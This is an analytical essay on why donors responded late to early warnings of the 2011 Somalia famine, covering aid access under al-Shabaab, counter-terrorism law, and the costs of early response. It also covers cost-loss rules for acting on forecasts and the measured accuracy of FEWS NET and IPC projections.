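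Yet donors already had malnutrition figures that showed an emergency. UN data cited by Hillier and Dempsey put the median rate of acute malnutrition in southern Somalia at 16% in August 2010, 25% in January 2011 and 36% in August 2011. The south had therefore passed the usual emergency threshold of 15% before the Deyr rains failed. Even the rise of nine percentage points by January did not bring a surge of money, so evidence of harm was not enough on its own. The famine declaration made it unmistakable that this was worse than another bad year in Somalia.

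The agencies had also spent months debating whether to give people food or cash, and they agreed on cash only when the declaration forced them to decide. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, favoured food. Its country offices received a margin on the value of the food they delivered, which gave them a financial reason to prefer it.

Bailey suggests that forecasters should predict malnutrition and deaths, so that officials get the numbers they respond to. These forecasts would also provide a benchmark for judging later whether early aid had worked. He acknowledges that they are difficult to make. They would solve only part of the problem, because a forecast of 50,000 deaths can be wrong, and an official afraid of a false alarm would still have a reason to wait.

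### Many donors and distant offices

No donor could prevent the famine alone, so none could be fully responsible for failing to prevent it. One aid professional told Bailey that officials allocating money in different capitals had probably never met and didn't know each other's names. Each could assume "someone else will" pay. Some monitoring bodies were also less alarmed than FEWS NET and FSNAU, which may have made at least one major donor hesitate. Bailey suspects officials used the disagreement as an excuse, since the overall warning was clear enough to act on.

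The aid agencies had tried to solve this problem by naming a "provider of last resort" for each type of aid, but this achieved little for food. The provider was WFP, which had withdrawn from southern and central Somalia in January 2010 after repeated attacks on its staff. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled much of the area, then banned it from returning. WFP kept the role although it could not do the job, and nobody replaced it. The group of food agencies that it led apparently held no meetings in the last five months of 2010, when the first warnings appeared. The group met twice in January and February 2011, and then not again until just before the famine declaration.

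The distance between donors' regional staff and their headquarters made the delay worse. Aid officials from the European Commission, Britain and the US met in Kenya as early as December 2010 to coordinate their response, according to Hillier and Dempsey. But most donors' regional staff could not get large sums from headquarters until malnutrition was dangerously high and the media were covering the crisis.

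Agencies had similar trouble internally. Local staff often emailed warnings to managers who might receive more than 100 messages a day, and some staff then considered their part done. In one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would put them over budget, not knowing that the agency had funding arrangements to prevent this. Some agencies made the crisis an organization-wide priority in February 2011, but Oxfam and Save the Children did so only at the end of June and in early July. Hillier and Dempsey report this delay in their briefing for the two charities.

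### Hoping for rain

The agencies had set their 2011 appeal for Somalia at $530 million, using assessments from September 2010, before the Deyr rains failed. They did not fully revise it until the end of July 2011, and by August it exceeded $1 billion. Reopening the appeal earlier would have meant renegotiating plans they had just finished, so they chose to keep it and hope for decent rains in the spring. Agencies in Kenya also said that hoping for rain was one of their main reasons for not acting sooner.

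The agencies needed more money whether or not the spring rains were good, because even good rains could not have ended the crisis before the summer. The hope for good rains had some basis, since in March FEWS NET still treated their failure as the worst case.

Agencies also doubted that donors would pay. One of Bailey's interviewees said that launching a new appeal when the existing one was only 35% funded "would have looked ridiculous". The agencies therefore did not ask for more because they had received so little, and donors had no new request to prompt them to give. Hillier and Dempsey add that recent appeals for Somalia had reflected what agencies could deliver in a war zone, so the amounts requested understated what people needed.

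Donors and agencies distrusted each other, which made the figures even less informative. Donors suspected agencies of exaggerating and assumed they needed less than they asked for. Agencies knew this, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Even if the agencies had doubled the appeal in April, some donors might have treated the increase as a bargaining tactic.

### A country always in emergency

One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Mark Bradbury had called this the "normalization of crisis" in 1998, meaning that donors gradually come to accept conditions they would treat as an emergency elsewhere. Malnutrition in many parts of Somalia was always above the emergency threshold, so donors could not tell from it whether 2011 would be unusual.

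The IPC map has the same limitation. An area's death rate can nearly double while the area stays in Phase 4, so a donor who looked only at the map's colours would see no change.

Donors had some reason to be sceptical, because in most years when the warning maps showed red, no famine followed. But they could have distinguished 2011 from an ordinary bad year by the trends in grain prices and malnutrition in the south, which had both risen sharply by March.

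### The need for pictures

Media coverage can overcome an official's caution by making delay politically risky. One interviewee said news reports of an emergency had prompted a minister's office to call with instructions to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But reporters can film suffering only after it has begun. Before Niger's 2010 food crisis, a charity worker struggled to persuade a reporter to visit because there were no dead cattle to film. According to Bailey, many people credited Save the Children's media work in the Dadaab refugee camps with getting donors to respond to Somalia in 2011.

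Worse disasters attract both more reporters and more money, so it is hard to test whether coverage itself changes aid. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this by looking at what else was in the news at the time. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%.

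They then compared disasters that happened when the news was busy with similar ones when it was quiet. Their two measures of busy news were the Olympic Games and the time the evening news spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither affects how badly disaster victims abroad need help, so if victims receive less relief when the news is busy, the likely reason is that their disaster got less coverage.

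An economics blog post, *natural disasters and news media bias* (2017), quotes the results. When the top three news stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a large increase, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by four percentage points and its chance of relief by three. Dividing three by four gives a rough estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points, but only for disasters that other news could keep off the air. A disaster during the Olympics was 5% less likely to make the news and 6% less likely to receive relief.

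The estimate of 75 points is based on the assumption that competing news reduces relief only by reducing coverage of the disaster. If a major political story also distracts the officials who approve relief, the estimate is too high. This is less of a problem with the Olympics, which give aid officials little extra work.

Eisensee and Strömberg also found that a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of television coverage. Yet droughts were among the disasters most likely to receive relief, so officials did not rely on television alone. The study has limited relevance to Somalia in 2011 because it excludes emergencies caused by war. It also measures whether a disaster received any relief, not how much or how soon. For most of the period, an ambassador could initially give at most $25,000.

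More recent data suggest that news coverage is still a poor source of early pressure on donors. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign media covered droughts less than earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and their coverage depended strongly on the number of deaths. Donors who wait for news coverage will therefore often act only after people have died.

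Other researchers give the media a smaller role. Bailey cites Olsen and colleagues (2003), who studied emergencies from the 1990s and early 2000s and found that coverage was rarely decisive and that donors' security interests usually mattered more. Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005) examined US disaster aid from 1964 to 1995 and, in Bailey's summary, found that foreign policy had the most influence on whether the US responded, and the media only a marginal effect. But Bailey's 2013 study also reports a finding that one *New York Times* article brought more American aid than 1,500 deaths. These results are compatible if foreign policy decides most cases, while coverage decides the close ones and increases the amount of aid.

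Coverage can also follow political attention. Eisensee and Strömberg cite Mermin's 1997 study of the 1992 US intervention in Somalia, which found that influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before the networks decided to cover it. People often attribute that intervention to television. In 2011, the reports from the camps, the famine declaration and the surge in funding came within weeks of each other. The declaration was also a major news story, so its effect on funding is hard to separate from the effect of the pictures from the camps.

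### Were the warnings usable?

Levine, Crosskey and Abdinoor (2011) put part of the blame on the warnings themselves. Their paper, *System failure*, drew on a US-funded project in the herding areas of Kenya, Ethiopia and Somalia. They wrote it in 2009, after an earlier late response to drought, and finalized it during the 2011 famine. According to the paper, early-warning bulletins contained reports of failed rains and harvests but very little about how or when anyone should act. Agencies did not know how to work out what the failures meant for families, or disagreed so much that they did nothing.

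The agencies' own contingency plans covered a generic "drought" or "flood" and listed projects to start in an "alert" or "emergency" phase, but they too lacked clear criteria for when that phase began. They also rarely assigned responsibility for tasks. At a workshop in Mandera, on the Kenyan border, one agency planned to truck water to an unused pasture so that herds could graze there. Other agencies were relying on the same pasture as a last reserve, and the agencies had never discussed the conflict.

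Without a timetable, aid can arrive at the wrong time. Bailey cites evaluations of earlier droughts that found agencies had delivered fodder when pasture was already recovering and seeds after the rains had passed.

FEWS NET's staff defended their work in Tatalovic's 2011 news article *Forecasters 'warned of Horn of Africa drought' last year*. Chris Hillbruner said that FEWS NET had been very confident that the Deyr rains would be poor, and that technical experts had agreed about the situation for five months. His colleague Chris Funk said that forecasting technology had outpaced the systems for responding. Hillier and Dempsey argue that decision-makers had accurate and timely information and chose not to act.

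Molly Hellmuth, a climate researcher at Columbia University, wanted forecasts to include recommended actions and their scale. Her colleague Simon Mason had assessed other warning systems and found that forecasters avoided strong warnings for fear of being wrong. Hillbruner denied that forecasters in the Horn had done this. The March alert supports him, because FEWS NET raised the possibility of famine even though climate models pointed to near-normal or slightly poor rains.

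FEWS NET recommended early support for livelihoods in November 2010, large-scale emergency assistance in March 2011 and the activation of response plans in May, so the criticism that the warnings lacked advice is only partly fair. But donors lacked a plan that set out how much each of them should pay, by what date and for what. FEWS NET could have suggested amounts and deadlines, but it had no power to assign tasks to other organizations.

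Agencies would also have needed money to act on a usable warning. The charity HelpAge International began preparing for the drought in response to the forecasts, but could not raise enough funds before the crisis. Levine and colleagues had first tried a technical solution, holding a workshop to introduce agencies to a method for estimating how a drought would affect household food and income. Participants were interested, but very little changed, and the project team came to think the problem lay in the whole system.

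### An older pattern

Bailey cites *Famine Early Warning and Response* (1995), in which Buchanan-Smith and Davies had already documented the gap between warning and response in Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and Kenya. In Sudan in 1991, for example, donors held back from helping a government that had criticized the first Gulf war.

Those cases predate the IPC scale and many improvements in forecasting. But the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Managing the risk, not the crisis* reports that evaluators found much the same failure in the Sahel in 2005 and 2010, and in Kenya in 2005–06 and 2008–09. Better forecasts had not been enough to make donors pay earlier. In *Famine forecasting systems still failing to spur action* (2013), Bailey cautions that continuing to improve the forecasts is easier than dealing with the political failures.

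Donors acted faster in the Sahel in 2012 than they had in Somalia, even though the forecast was milder. FEWS NET expected conditions in the Sahel to get no worse than Phase 3, while parts of the Horn were in Phase 4. Niger's president had appealed for help in October 2011, while parts of Somalia were still in famine, and one charity worker described the response as "almost a blank cheque". Bailey attributes this mainly to shame over the previous year's failure. That fits the incentive argument, since officials now had more reason to fear blame for being late. The generosity did not last, and a large funding gap opened as needs grew.

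## Could earlier money have reached people in southern Somalia?

Officials' fear of a false alarm helps explain why money came late, but earlier money might not have fed anyone. Southern Somalia was a war zone, al-Shabaab controlled most of it, and aid workers risked prison under US law. A UN-led evaluation for the IASC, the committee through which UN agencies and charities coordinate, concluded that aid reached most people in time in Ethiopia and Kenya but failed to prevent famine in Somalia. Donors had similar reasons to wait in all three countries, so something else must have made the outcome worse in Somalia.

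Bailey also co-wrote the clearest statement of this rival explanation, *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013). Seal and Bailey argue that an agency needs five things to respond to a warning in time, and that Somalia posed severe problems with all five. The definitions below are theirs, and the last column is a judgement based on the events of 2009–11.

| Condition | What it means | Who could have changed it in early 2011 |
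|---|---|---|
| Presence | The agency or a partner is already in the area | Agencies |
| Access | The warring parties let it reach people in need | Mostly al-Shabaab |
| Operational capacity | It has the staff and supplies to work at the necessary scale | Agencies, slowly |
| Funding | It can get enough money in time | Donors |
| Legal protection | It can work without fear of prosecution | Donor governments, above all the US |

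These conditions apply to each agency separately, not to the country as a whole. In 2011 WFP was not present in al-Shabaab's areas and had no access to them, while the Red Cross was present and had access. How much earlier money could have helped therefore depended heavily on which agency received it.

### The World Food Programme's exit

WFP had fed far more Somalis than any other agency. When the charity CARE stopped its food operations in 2009, WFP began feeding the roughly one million people CARE had served. According to *Somalia*, an independent evaluation for WFP (Nicholson, Longley and colleagues, 2012), WFP reached between 3.2 and 3.5 million people that year. On 5 January 2010, WFP withdrew from the areas al-Shabaab controlled.

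WFP had several reasons to leave. Fourteen of its staff and contractors were killed between 2006 and early 2012. Insurgents were demanding payment for security, according to Brookings' *Famine in Somalia Once Again*. Al-Shabaab also wanted its territory to grow its own food, and in 2009 WFP was bringing almost 30,000 tonnes a month into Somalia. That year, UN monitors released preliminary findings that armed groups, including al-Shabaab, were taking large amounts of food aid. Seal and Bailey think US law and the pressure that came with it may also have contributed.

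WFP left without a contingency plan and without consulting the other UN agencies, although it ran their flights and security. UNICEF agreed to take over its nutrition work, but the two agencies took eight months to finalize the arrangement. According to WFP's *Summary Evaluation Report* (2012), WFP expected al-Shabaab to lift its ban and did too little to find other ways of working or to press for another agency to take its place.

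One grant shows the limits of funding without access. In August 2009 WFP asked the UN Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) for $25 million to buy food. CERF released the money in January 2010, just as WFP was pulling out. WFP kept the money, a decision its Somalia office later acknowledged was a mistake. WFP eventually agreed to give UNICEF 1,000 tonnes of a corn and soya blend.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) filled part of the gap, giving food to about 464,000 Somalis in 2009 and 684,000 in 2010. The number of people WFP fed fell by at least 1.2 million over the same period, so the ICRC made up less than a fifth of the loss. According to FEWS NET's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity* (2013), food aid was a significant part of Somalia's cereal supply in 2008–09, but very little arrived in the south in 2010 and much of 2011. Most of the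 food aid had therefore stopped before the Deyr rains failed.

### Working under al-Shabaab

Agencies that stayed had to accept al-Shabaab's terms. Jackson and Aynte (2013), in *Talking to the other side*, reconstructed these terms from more than 80 interviews with aid workers, civilians and former al-Shabaab officials. An agency first had to register, which could cost up to $10,000, and promise not to spread its religion. It might then have to disclose its budget and its staff's names, and sometimes pay a further tax based on the project's size or type. Al-Shabaab's humanitarian officers monitored the work and forced civilians to report on it. Agencies that broke the rules faced expulsion, more taxes or violence.

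Al-Shabaab wanted to look like a government and to profit from aid, but many of its members believed that aid workers were spies. Even if an agency negotiated access, the agreement might not last. *Negotiating with Al Shabaab* (Belliveu, 2015) reports that the group often replaced its officials, so agencies struggled to build the relationships that access depended on.

Médecins Sans Frontières, the ICRC, the Somali Red Crescent and Islamic charities nevertheless kept working in al-Shabaab's areas before and during the famine, with some restrictions. Seal and Bailey point out that these organizations operated largely outside the UN-led system for coordinating aid. The UN backed Somalia's transitional government and had authorized the African Union force that was fighting al-Shabaab, so agencies in its system could hardly appear neutral. Their long presence may also have helped Médecins Sans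 Frontières and the ICRC, which had stayed when the state collapsed in 1991 and most agencies withdrew to Nairobi.

Operational capacity was weak even where agencies had permission to work. Attacks on aid workers rose from 14 in 2007 to 51 in 2008, and both al-Shabaab and forces allied with the government were probably responsible. The number later fell, perhaps because fewer aid workers remained. Most agencies managed their projects from Nairobi and relied on local organizations. WFP had 45 local partners in 2006 and 169 in 2010, many with very limited capacity or ties to a particular clan or faction. Money can pay for more staff and better supervision, but hiring and training take months.

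Al-Shabaab also made it harder for people to reach aid elsewhere, and earlier funding could not have removed its restrictions. Seal and Bailey cite reports that the group restricted the movement of people trying to flee and taxed farmers in ways that probably deepened the hunger.

### Sanctions, prison terms and the fall in funding

Bailey explains that US law created two risks for aid workers. Presidential sanctions orders made it a crime to pay al-Shabaab or do other financial business with it. The material-support statute made it a crime to give goods or services to a designated foreign terrorist organization. If al-Shabaab took an agency's aid, the agency's workers could face up to 15 years in prison.

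These laws conflicted with al-Shabaab's terms. An agency that paid the registration fee gained access but risked prosecution, and one that refused might have to leave. Seal and Bailey describe widespread fear of prosecution but no actual case, though an agency's lawyers would have had to take a possible 15-year sentence seriously.

The law also reduced the money available. Funding for south-central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the US gave less. The US withdrew in 2010 partly because WFP's staff could be personally liable under the sanctions rules. USAID had supplied about two-thirds of WFP's contributions for Somalia in 2007 and 2008, so WFP had little other money to rely on. The number of donors supporting WFP's work in Somalia also fell, from 20 in 2009 to nine in 2010. Agencies that still received grants had to pass extensive checks against diversion, which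 raised their costs and slowed them down.

After the famine declaration, the US partly relaxed its restrictions and announced that aid it funded could enter areas under al-Shabaab's control. Al-Shabaab was still a designated terrorist organization and controlled much of the south, so the US government could have made the same change in March, when FEWS NET first warned of a possible famine. The legal risk was a real obstacle for aid agencies, but the US government had the power to reduce it earlier. The delay attributed to the law was therefore partly a result of a donor waiting for proof of famine.

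Access remained uncertain despite the change in US policy. Around the time of the famine declaration, al-Shabaab reportedly announced that it was lifting its own restrictions, then denied having done so and denied that there was a famine.

### Was aid diverted, or deliberately withheld?

Donors in 2010 had good reason to fear that their food would be diverted and help pay for a war in which aid workers were among the targets. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials and local strongmen routinely took aid meant for the public, and foreign money kept the corrupt government of Siad Barre in power. In the early 1990s, agencies paid armed guards and local authorities in Mogadishu as much as $100,000 a week.

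In a March 2010 report, UN monitors accused WFP's staff and partners of diverting food. Nicholson and colleagues call the various allegations against WFP "largely unproven". They report that three audits between 2008 and 2010 found the Somalia office unsatisfactory, with recurring weaknesses in how it checked food deliveries against the number of people fed. With such poor records, WFP would have had trouble disproving the allegations.

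In September 2011 the transitional government, like al-Shabaab, was taking or blocking aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Aid delivery remains a central obstacle in Somalia's famine*, yet donors continued to support the government. Most of the aid was getting only as far as the Kenyan border region, several days' walk away.

The restrictions may have increased the risk of aid being diverted to al-Shabaab, which they were meant to reduce. *Al-Shabaab engagement with aid agencies*, a summary from the London think tank ODI, argues that comprehensive dialogue with the group was critical to lowering this risk because agencies could make clear what they would and would not accept. Jackson and Aynte found that counter-terrorism rules discouraged agencies from talking to al-Shabaab openly, and that taxes on aid agencies were only a small part of the group's tax income. Cutting off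 aid would therefore have hurt its finances only a little, though it may also have denied al-Shabaab some of the credit for services in its territory.

Some critics suspect that donors withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab by letting conditions in its territory deteriorate. Bailey calls this troubling but unproven. Seal and Bailey describe international attempts to blockade al-Shabaab's areas as a strategy to weaken the group, and they blame the famine on politically motivated acts and omissions by several governments as well as by al-Shabaab. They accept that the facts about who did what, and why, may never come out.

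The fall in funding doesn't show whether a government was worried about diversion or trying to weaken al-Shabaab, because it would have sent less in either case. The relaxation after July doesn't show this either, since news of a famine would have put the government under pressure whatever its motive. The evidence does support the more modest claim in the Feinstein International Center's *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012* that legal constraints from counter-terrorism outweighed humanitarian concerns.

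### What agencies managed after July 2011

Agencies expanded their work in southern Somalia within about two months of the famine declaration, while the war continued. From September 2011 to March 2012, 14 charities gave out cash or vouchers in south-central Somalia, according to the Cash and Voucher Monitoring Group's *Somalia cash and voucher transfer programme*. The CALP Network's *Study on Cash and Protection in Somalia* reports that one consortium reached 79,002 households, or about 475,000 people, in Lower Juba, Gedo, Mudug, Hiran and Mogadishu. The ICRC increased its food aid to 1.1 million people over the year.

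This is the best evidence that earlier money could have reached people. The charities did not need a peace agreement or WFP's return to distribute cash, nor did they need the trucks and warehouses that had made food aid visible. Some charities had been exploring cash in the first half of 2011, before they had large-scale funding.

However, conditions were easier in some respects in the autumn than in the spring. The transitional government established itself in Mogadishu only in August, which probably made the capital easier to work in, and the US had relaxed its rules. The consortium's list also does not include Lower Shabelle, Bay or Bakool, where famine was worst outside the capital, although other charities may have worked there.

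WFP's own figures are the strongest evidence that earlier money could not have reached people in southern Somalia. Its donations recovered after the famine declaration, and its headquarters pushed to feed more people than staff in Somalia could reach. Yet it distributed about 106,000 tonnes of food in 2011, almost the same as in 2010. Some of the food bought with the new money would have arrived only in 2012, but the flat total suggests that after the declaration the ban limited WFP more than its budget did.

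The spring was the better time to act in another respect, because agencies that al-Shabaab later restricted could still have spent new money in the south in March 2011. Al-Shabaab banned 16 more UN agencies and charities that November, and in January 2012 it ordered the ICRC to stop distributing food. A rapid expansion of aid might have provoked the bans sooner, since WFP's large deliveries had angered al-Shabaab in 2009. Even so, a few months of work before a ban would have come before deaths peaked.

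### Would there have been food to buy?

Cash helps only if traders can bring in more grain. If they can't, families with cash outbid their neighbours, the price rises, and the same amount of food goes to different people. FSNAU and FEWS NET concluded from market studies in March and July 2011 that traders could meet the extra demand, even under al-Shabaab. WFP, which finished its analysis only after famine was declared, found persistent shortages and little capacity among traders to import more.

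USAID responded to WFP's analysis with a programme to increase the sorghum supply, but could not deliver the grain through Mogadishu until early 2012. By then the new harvest was bringing prices down anyway, so it remained unclear which analysis was right. A cautious plan in March would have combined cash with support for grain imports.

Families could also have bought more food with cash given earlier. In March 2011, sorghum in Baidoa cost 2.3 times as much as a year earlier. By June, sorghum in the surrounding Bay region cost 3.4 times as much as a year earlier. If prices were similar in March and June 2010, a family could have bought almost 50% more sorghum with $50 in March 2011 than in June.

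### What money in March could have changed

Oxfam's *A Shift in Focus* (2012) credits the expansion of aid after July, along with the efforts of Somalis, with saving many lives. Oxfam was one of the agencies involved, and the effect of the aid is hard to separate from that of good rains and falling cereal prices, which also helped end the famine. The later aid does show that agencies could deliver in the south.

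A rough calculation gives a sense of what was at stake. Suppose donors had released money on 15 March, and agencies had needed two months to expand, as they did after July. By mid-May, on the assumption used earlier for the pace of deaths, about 80,000 of the estimated 258,000 had died, leaving roughly 180,000 still to come. The number of lives saved would then be

180,000 × share of people at risk whom aid reached × reduction in their excess deaths

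If aid had reached a quarter of those people and cut their excess deaths by 40%, it would have saved about 18,000 lives. If it had reached half of them and cut deaths by 60%, it would have saved about 54,000. These percentages are assumptions. Reaching a quarter is at least plausible, since the ICRC gave food to 1.1 million people in 2011, more than a quarter of the 4 million Somalis in crisis that September. Saving 54,000 would probably have required the US to relax its rules at the same time.

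Earlier money could have paid for cash programmes, for the work of agencies that still had access, and for food and treatment in Mogadishu and along the border. It could not have ended the drought, replaced WFP's deliveries within a few months or forced al-Shabaab to let people leave. To prevent the famine altogether, donors would probably have had to act in 2009 or 2010, by keeping up funding for the south and finding another agency to take over from WFP.

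Even aid that entered the south might have missed many of the people dying there. Majid and McDowell (2012), in *Hidden dimensions of the Somalia famine*, found that minority groups, many of them settled farmers, suffered most in both the 2011 famine and that of the early 1990s. The agencies' local partners often belonged to more powerful groups, and Nicholson and colleagues found that WFP had made little effort to understand how clan affected vulnerability. The CALP Network's *Final Evaluation of the Unconditional Cash and Voucher Response* describes a persistent dilemma in Somalia, where powerful people exploit both the aid and those it is meant for. To reach the farmers of Lower Shabelle, donors would have had to pay earlier and choose partners those farmers could trust.

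## When is it worth acting on an uncertain forecast?

A donor who acts on forecasts will sometimes pay to respond to a famine that doesn't come. Waiting for proof avoids that expense but means always paying late. The cost-loss rule, which forecasters use to decide when a warning justifies protective action, compares the two policies.

Let *C* be the cost of acting early, which the donor pays whether or not the crisis comes. Let *L* be the loss if it comes and nobody has acted early, including the cost of the late response. Let *p* be the probability of the crisis if nobody acts early. Acting costs *C* for certain, and waiting costs *p* × *L* on average, so acting is the cheaper policy when

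*p* > *C* / *L*

If early action costs $20 million and the crisis would cost $100 million, the donor should act on any probability above 20%.

This assumes that early action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction *e*, a donor who acts pays *C* and still bears the rest of the loss when the crisis comes. The condition becomes

*p* × *e* > *C* / *L*

If the costs stay the same and *e* is one half, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. It therefore depends on both the costs and how well early aid works.

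### What early and late responses cost

The best-known cost estimates for the Horn of Africa come from *The Economics of Early Response and Disaster Resilience* (Cabot Venton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2012), which the British aid ministry commissioned. The study models a drought as severe as that of 2011 in the southern grasslands of Wajir, a herding area of northern Kenya with about 367,000 people.

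| Response in Wajir | Food and other aid | Value of animals lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | $176m | $81m | $257m |
| Early, with traders buying half the adult animals that would otherwise die | $88m | $62m | $150m |
| Early, with fodder and veterinary care as well | $66m | $19m | $85m |

If *C* is $85 million and *L* is $257 million, the threshold is about 33%. For southern Ethiopia, where the model covered 2.8 million people, *C* is $209 million and *L* is $1,614 million, so the threshold is about 13%. Both thresholds double, to 66% and 26%, if early action works half as well as planned. Cabot Venton and colleagues caution against comparing the two countries' costs because the Ethiopian sample included more families with large herds, who gain most from selling animals early.

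The 33% figure is approximate because the $85 million is not quite the *C* in the rule. It includes $19 million of animals that die only if the drought comes, and it omits the $5.8 million for running the livestock programme. A donor who had to commit all the aid and the programme in advance would pay $72 million up front and lose another $19 million in animals in a drought. The threshold would then be 72 / (257 − 19), or about 30%.

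To get the totals, the researchers estimated how much food families would lack over the five years after the drought, using the kind of household calculation shown earlier for Bakool. They multiplied the missing tonnes by the cost of delivering a tonne of food and added 25% for water, health care and other aid. A second model estimated how many animals would die.

Much of the saving comes from the assumption that early food is cheaper. The researchers costed late food at $889 a tonne, WFP's figure for Kenya, and early food at $487, the cost in Ethiopia's safety net programme. In the scenario where traders buy animals early but nobody provides fodder or veterinary care, the amount of food needed falls by only 9%, yet the aid bill halves. About $73 million of the $107 million saved comes from cheaper food.

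Early food can be cheaper. In Niger in 2005, WFP's deliveries cost $7 per person in February and $23 by August, according to Hillier and Dempsey. But the price in an established Ethiopian programme may be a poor guide to the price in Wajir. If early food in Wajir cost as much as late food, the cheapest early response would cost $140 million, and the simple threshold would rise from 33% to 54%.

The benefit of fodder and veterinary care is also uncertain. The researchers simulated healthier animals by adding about 25% more rain to the model, and describe the result as only an initial indication. They also say that neither country had the capacity to buy enough animals.

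One assumption that raises the estimated savings from early action is that a late response would fill the whole food gap, which donors rarely do. In the first year, filling it would cost $186 a person in food aid, compared with the usual $54 in Kenya. Acting early saves donors less than the estimate suggests if they would never have paid that much, although people still go hungry when the gap isn't filled.

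The study assigns no monetary value to human lives, and including one would lower the threshold. Suppose a late response led to 1,000 more deaths, and a donor was willing to spend $50,000 to prevent each one. That would add $50 million to *L* and lower the Wajir threshold from 33% to 28%. In southern Somalia, where the famine killed far more people, deaths would dominate the calculation.

The study also doesn't account for false alarms. In its 20-year projection, a severe drought occurs every fifth year, and every early response is followed by one. Its estimate that each dollar spent on buying animals early returns $390 would therefore apply only in a drought year. The estimate also credits the purchases with savings from cheaper food, because the researchers divided the whole $107 million saving by the programme's $275,000 cost.

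Later work also suggests that early response saves money, but gives weaker support for the size of the saving. The UK Government's *The Economics of Early Response and Resilience* describes a second phase in 2013 that added Bangladesh, Mozambique and Niger, and notes how little solid data existed on whether early response was cheaper. In *The economics of resilience to drought in Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia*, written for USAID, Cabot Venton (2018) estimated that earlier and more proactive action could save donors 30% of their humanitarian spending, whereas aid costs fell by 50–62% in the Wajir model. Cabot Venton led both the 2012 and the 2018 work, so the later study is not independent confirmation. Trials of early cash, covered in a later section, test the result more directly.

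### Hits, misses and false alarms

The rule also needs a value for *p*, which IPC and FEWS NET projections don't give. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system that publishes weekly probabilities for Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and Phase 5 in 43 countries, 90 days ahead. A donor could use these probabilities directly as *p* if they were calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Pedersen says calibration is still a design goal and hasn't been demonstrated.

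The alternative is to estimate *p* from past forecasts. Every warning, or absence of a warning, has one of four results.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning given | Miss | Correct all-clear |

Overall accuracy is the share of forecasts that were correct, whether or not they predicted a crisis. It can be high even when the forecasts are useless. If five districts in 100 have a crisis, a forecaster who never warns anyone is 95% accurate and misses every crisis.

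Two other measures, precision and recall, are more useful to a donor. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a crisis, and recall is the share of crises that had a warning. A donor deciding whether to act on a warning can use precision as an estimate of *p*.

Suppose a forecaster issues ten drought warnings for places like Wajir, and only four droughts follow. Acting on every warning at $85 million each would cost a donor $850 million, while ignoring them all and responding late to the four droughts at $257 million each would cost $1,028 million. Acting on the warnings therefore saves $178 million despite six false alarms, though an official may still be blamed for all six.

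Donors also need enough lead time, the interval between the warning and the crisis. Later warnings are usually more certain, but they leave less time for aid to work. In the rule, *p* moves towards one or zero as the season develops, while *e* falls.

In a hypothetical case, there is a 40% chance in March of a crisis that would cost $100 million. Aid costs $15 million and would prevent 60% of the loss if sent in March, but only 25% if sent in July, when everyone will know whether the crisis has come. Acting in March saves $9 million on average (0.4 × 60 − 15). Waiting spares the donor the cost if the rains are good, but saves only $4 million on average (0.4 × (25 − 15)). March is the better choice as long as the aid costs less than about $23 million. Between that and $25 million, the donor should wait for July, and above $25 million the aid isn't worth sending at either time.

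### How accurate have the projections been?

Researchers usually score a projection by comparing it with analysts' later assessment of actual conditions. Backer and Billing (2021) did this for FEWS NET's projections from 2009 to 2020 in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, and found an accuracy of 84% across all phases. *Five levels of famine prevention* applied that figure to forecasts of Phase 3 or worse, but accuracy fell sharply as the phases became more severe. Wrong forecasts tended to be too pessimistic.

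*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) examined shorter-range projections since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen. Their average accuracy was 78%, compared with 76% for a rule that repeats the last assessment.

FEWS NET's advantage of two percentage points over simply predicting no change is a poor measure of its forecasts' value. Most areas stay in the same phase from one report to the next, so predicting no change scores well. But that rule can never warn that an area is about to get worse, which is what a donor needs to know. A better test would count only the areas whose phase changed.

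Accuracy also depends on the country. It was around 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions are fairly stable, and only 57% in Somalia, the lowest of all. Analysts' assumptions about rain and war are often wrong in Somalia. In late 2019, for example, forecasters expected poor rain there after a long dry period, but floods came instead. Bertetti and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Horn that traced most forecast errors to climate disasters and conflict that analysts had failed to predict.

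*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed accuracy scores for Somalia. It compares FEWS NET and IPC projections with each body's own later assessments for 2017 to 2025, using the food insecurity phase that covered most of each district.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of projections scored | 24 | 12 |
| Usual lead time | 4–8 months | 2–5 months |
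| Projected phase matched the later assessment | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projected phase was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projected phase was too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |

The IPC's projections matched the assessments slightly better than FEWS NET's did, but this doesn't show that the IPC forecasts better. FEWS NET was forecasting further ahead, and the researchers had to pair projections with assessments differently because the two bodies publish on different schedules. For both, more than 90% of the incorrect projections were off by a single phase.

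The errors matter most in Phases 3 and 4, where donors make most of their decisions. In those phases, the projections matched the outcome less than half the time, and districts projected to be in Phase 4 ended up in a lower phase more often than in Phase 4. The largest errors came near the end of major droughts or just after. In 2018, after the 2017 drought, FEWS NET's projections were too severe in more than 30 districts, so its analysts had expected the damage to last longer than it did.

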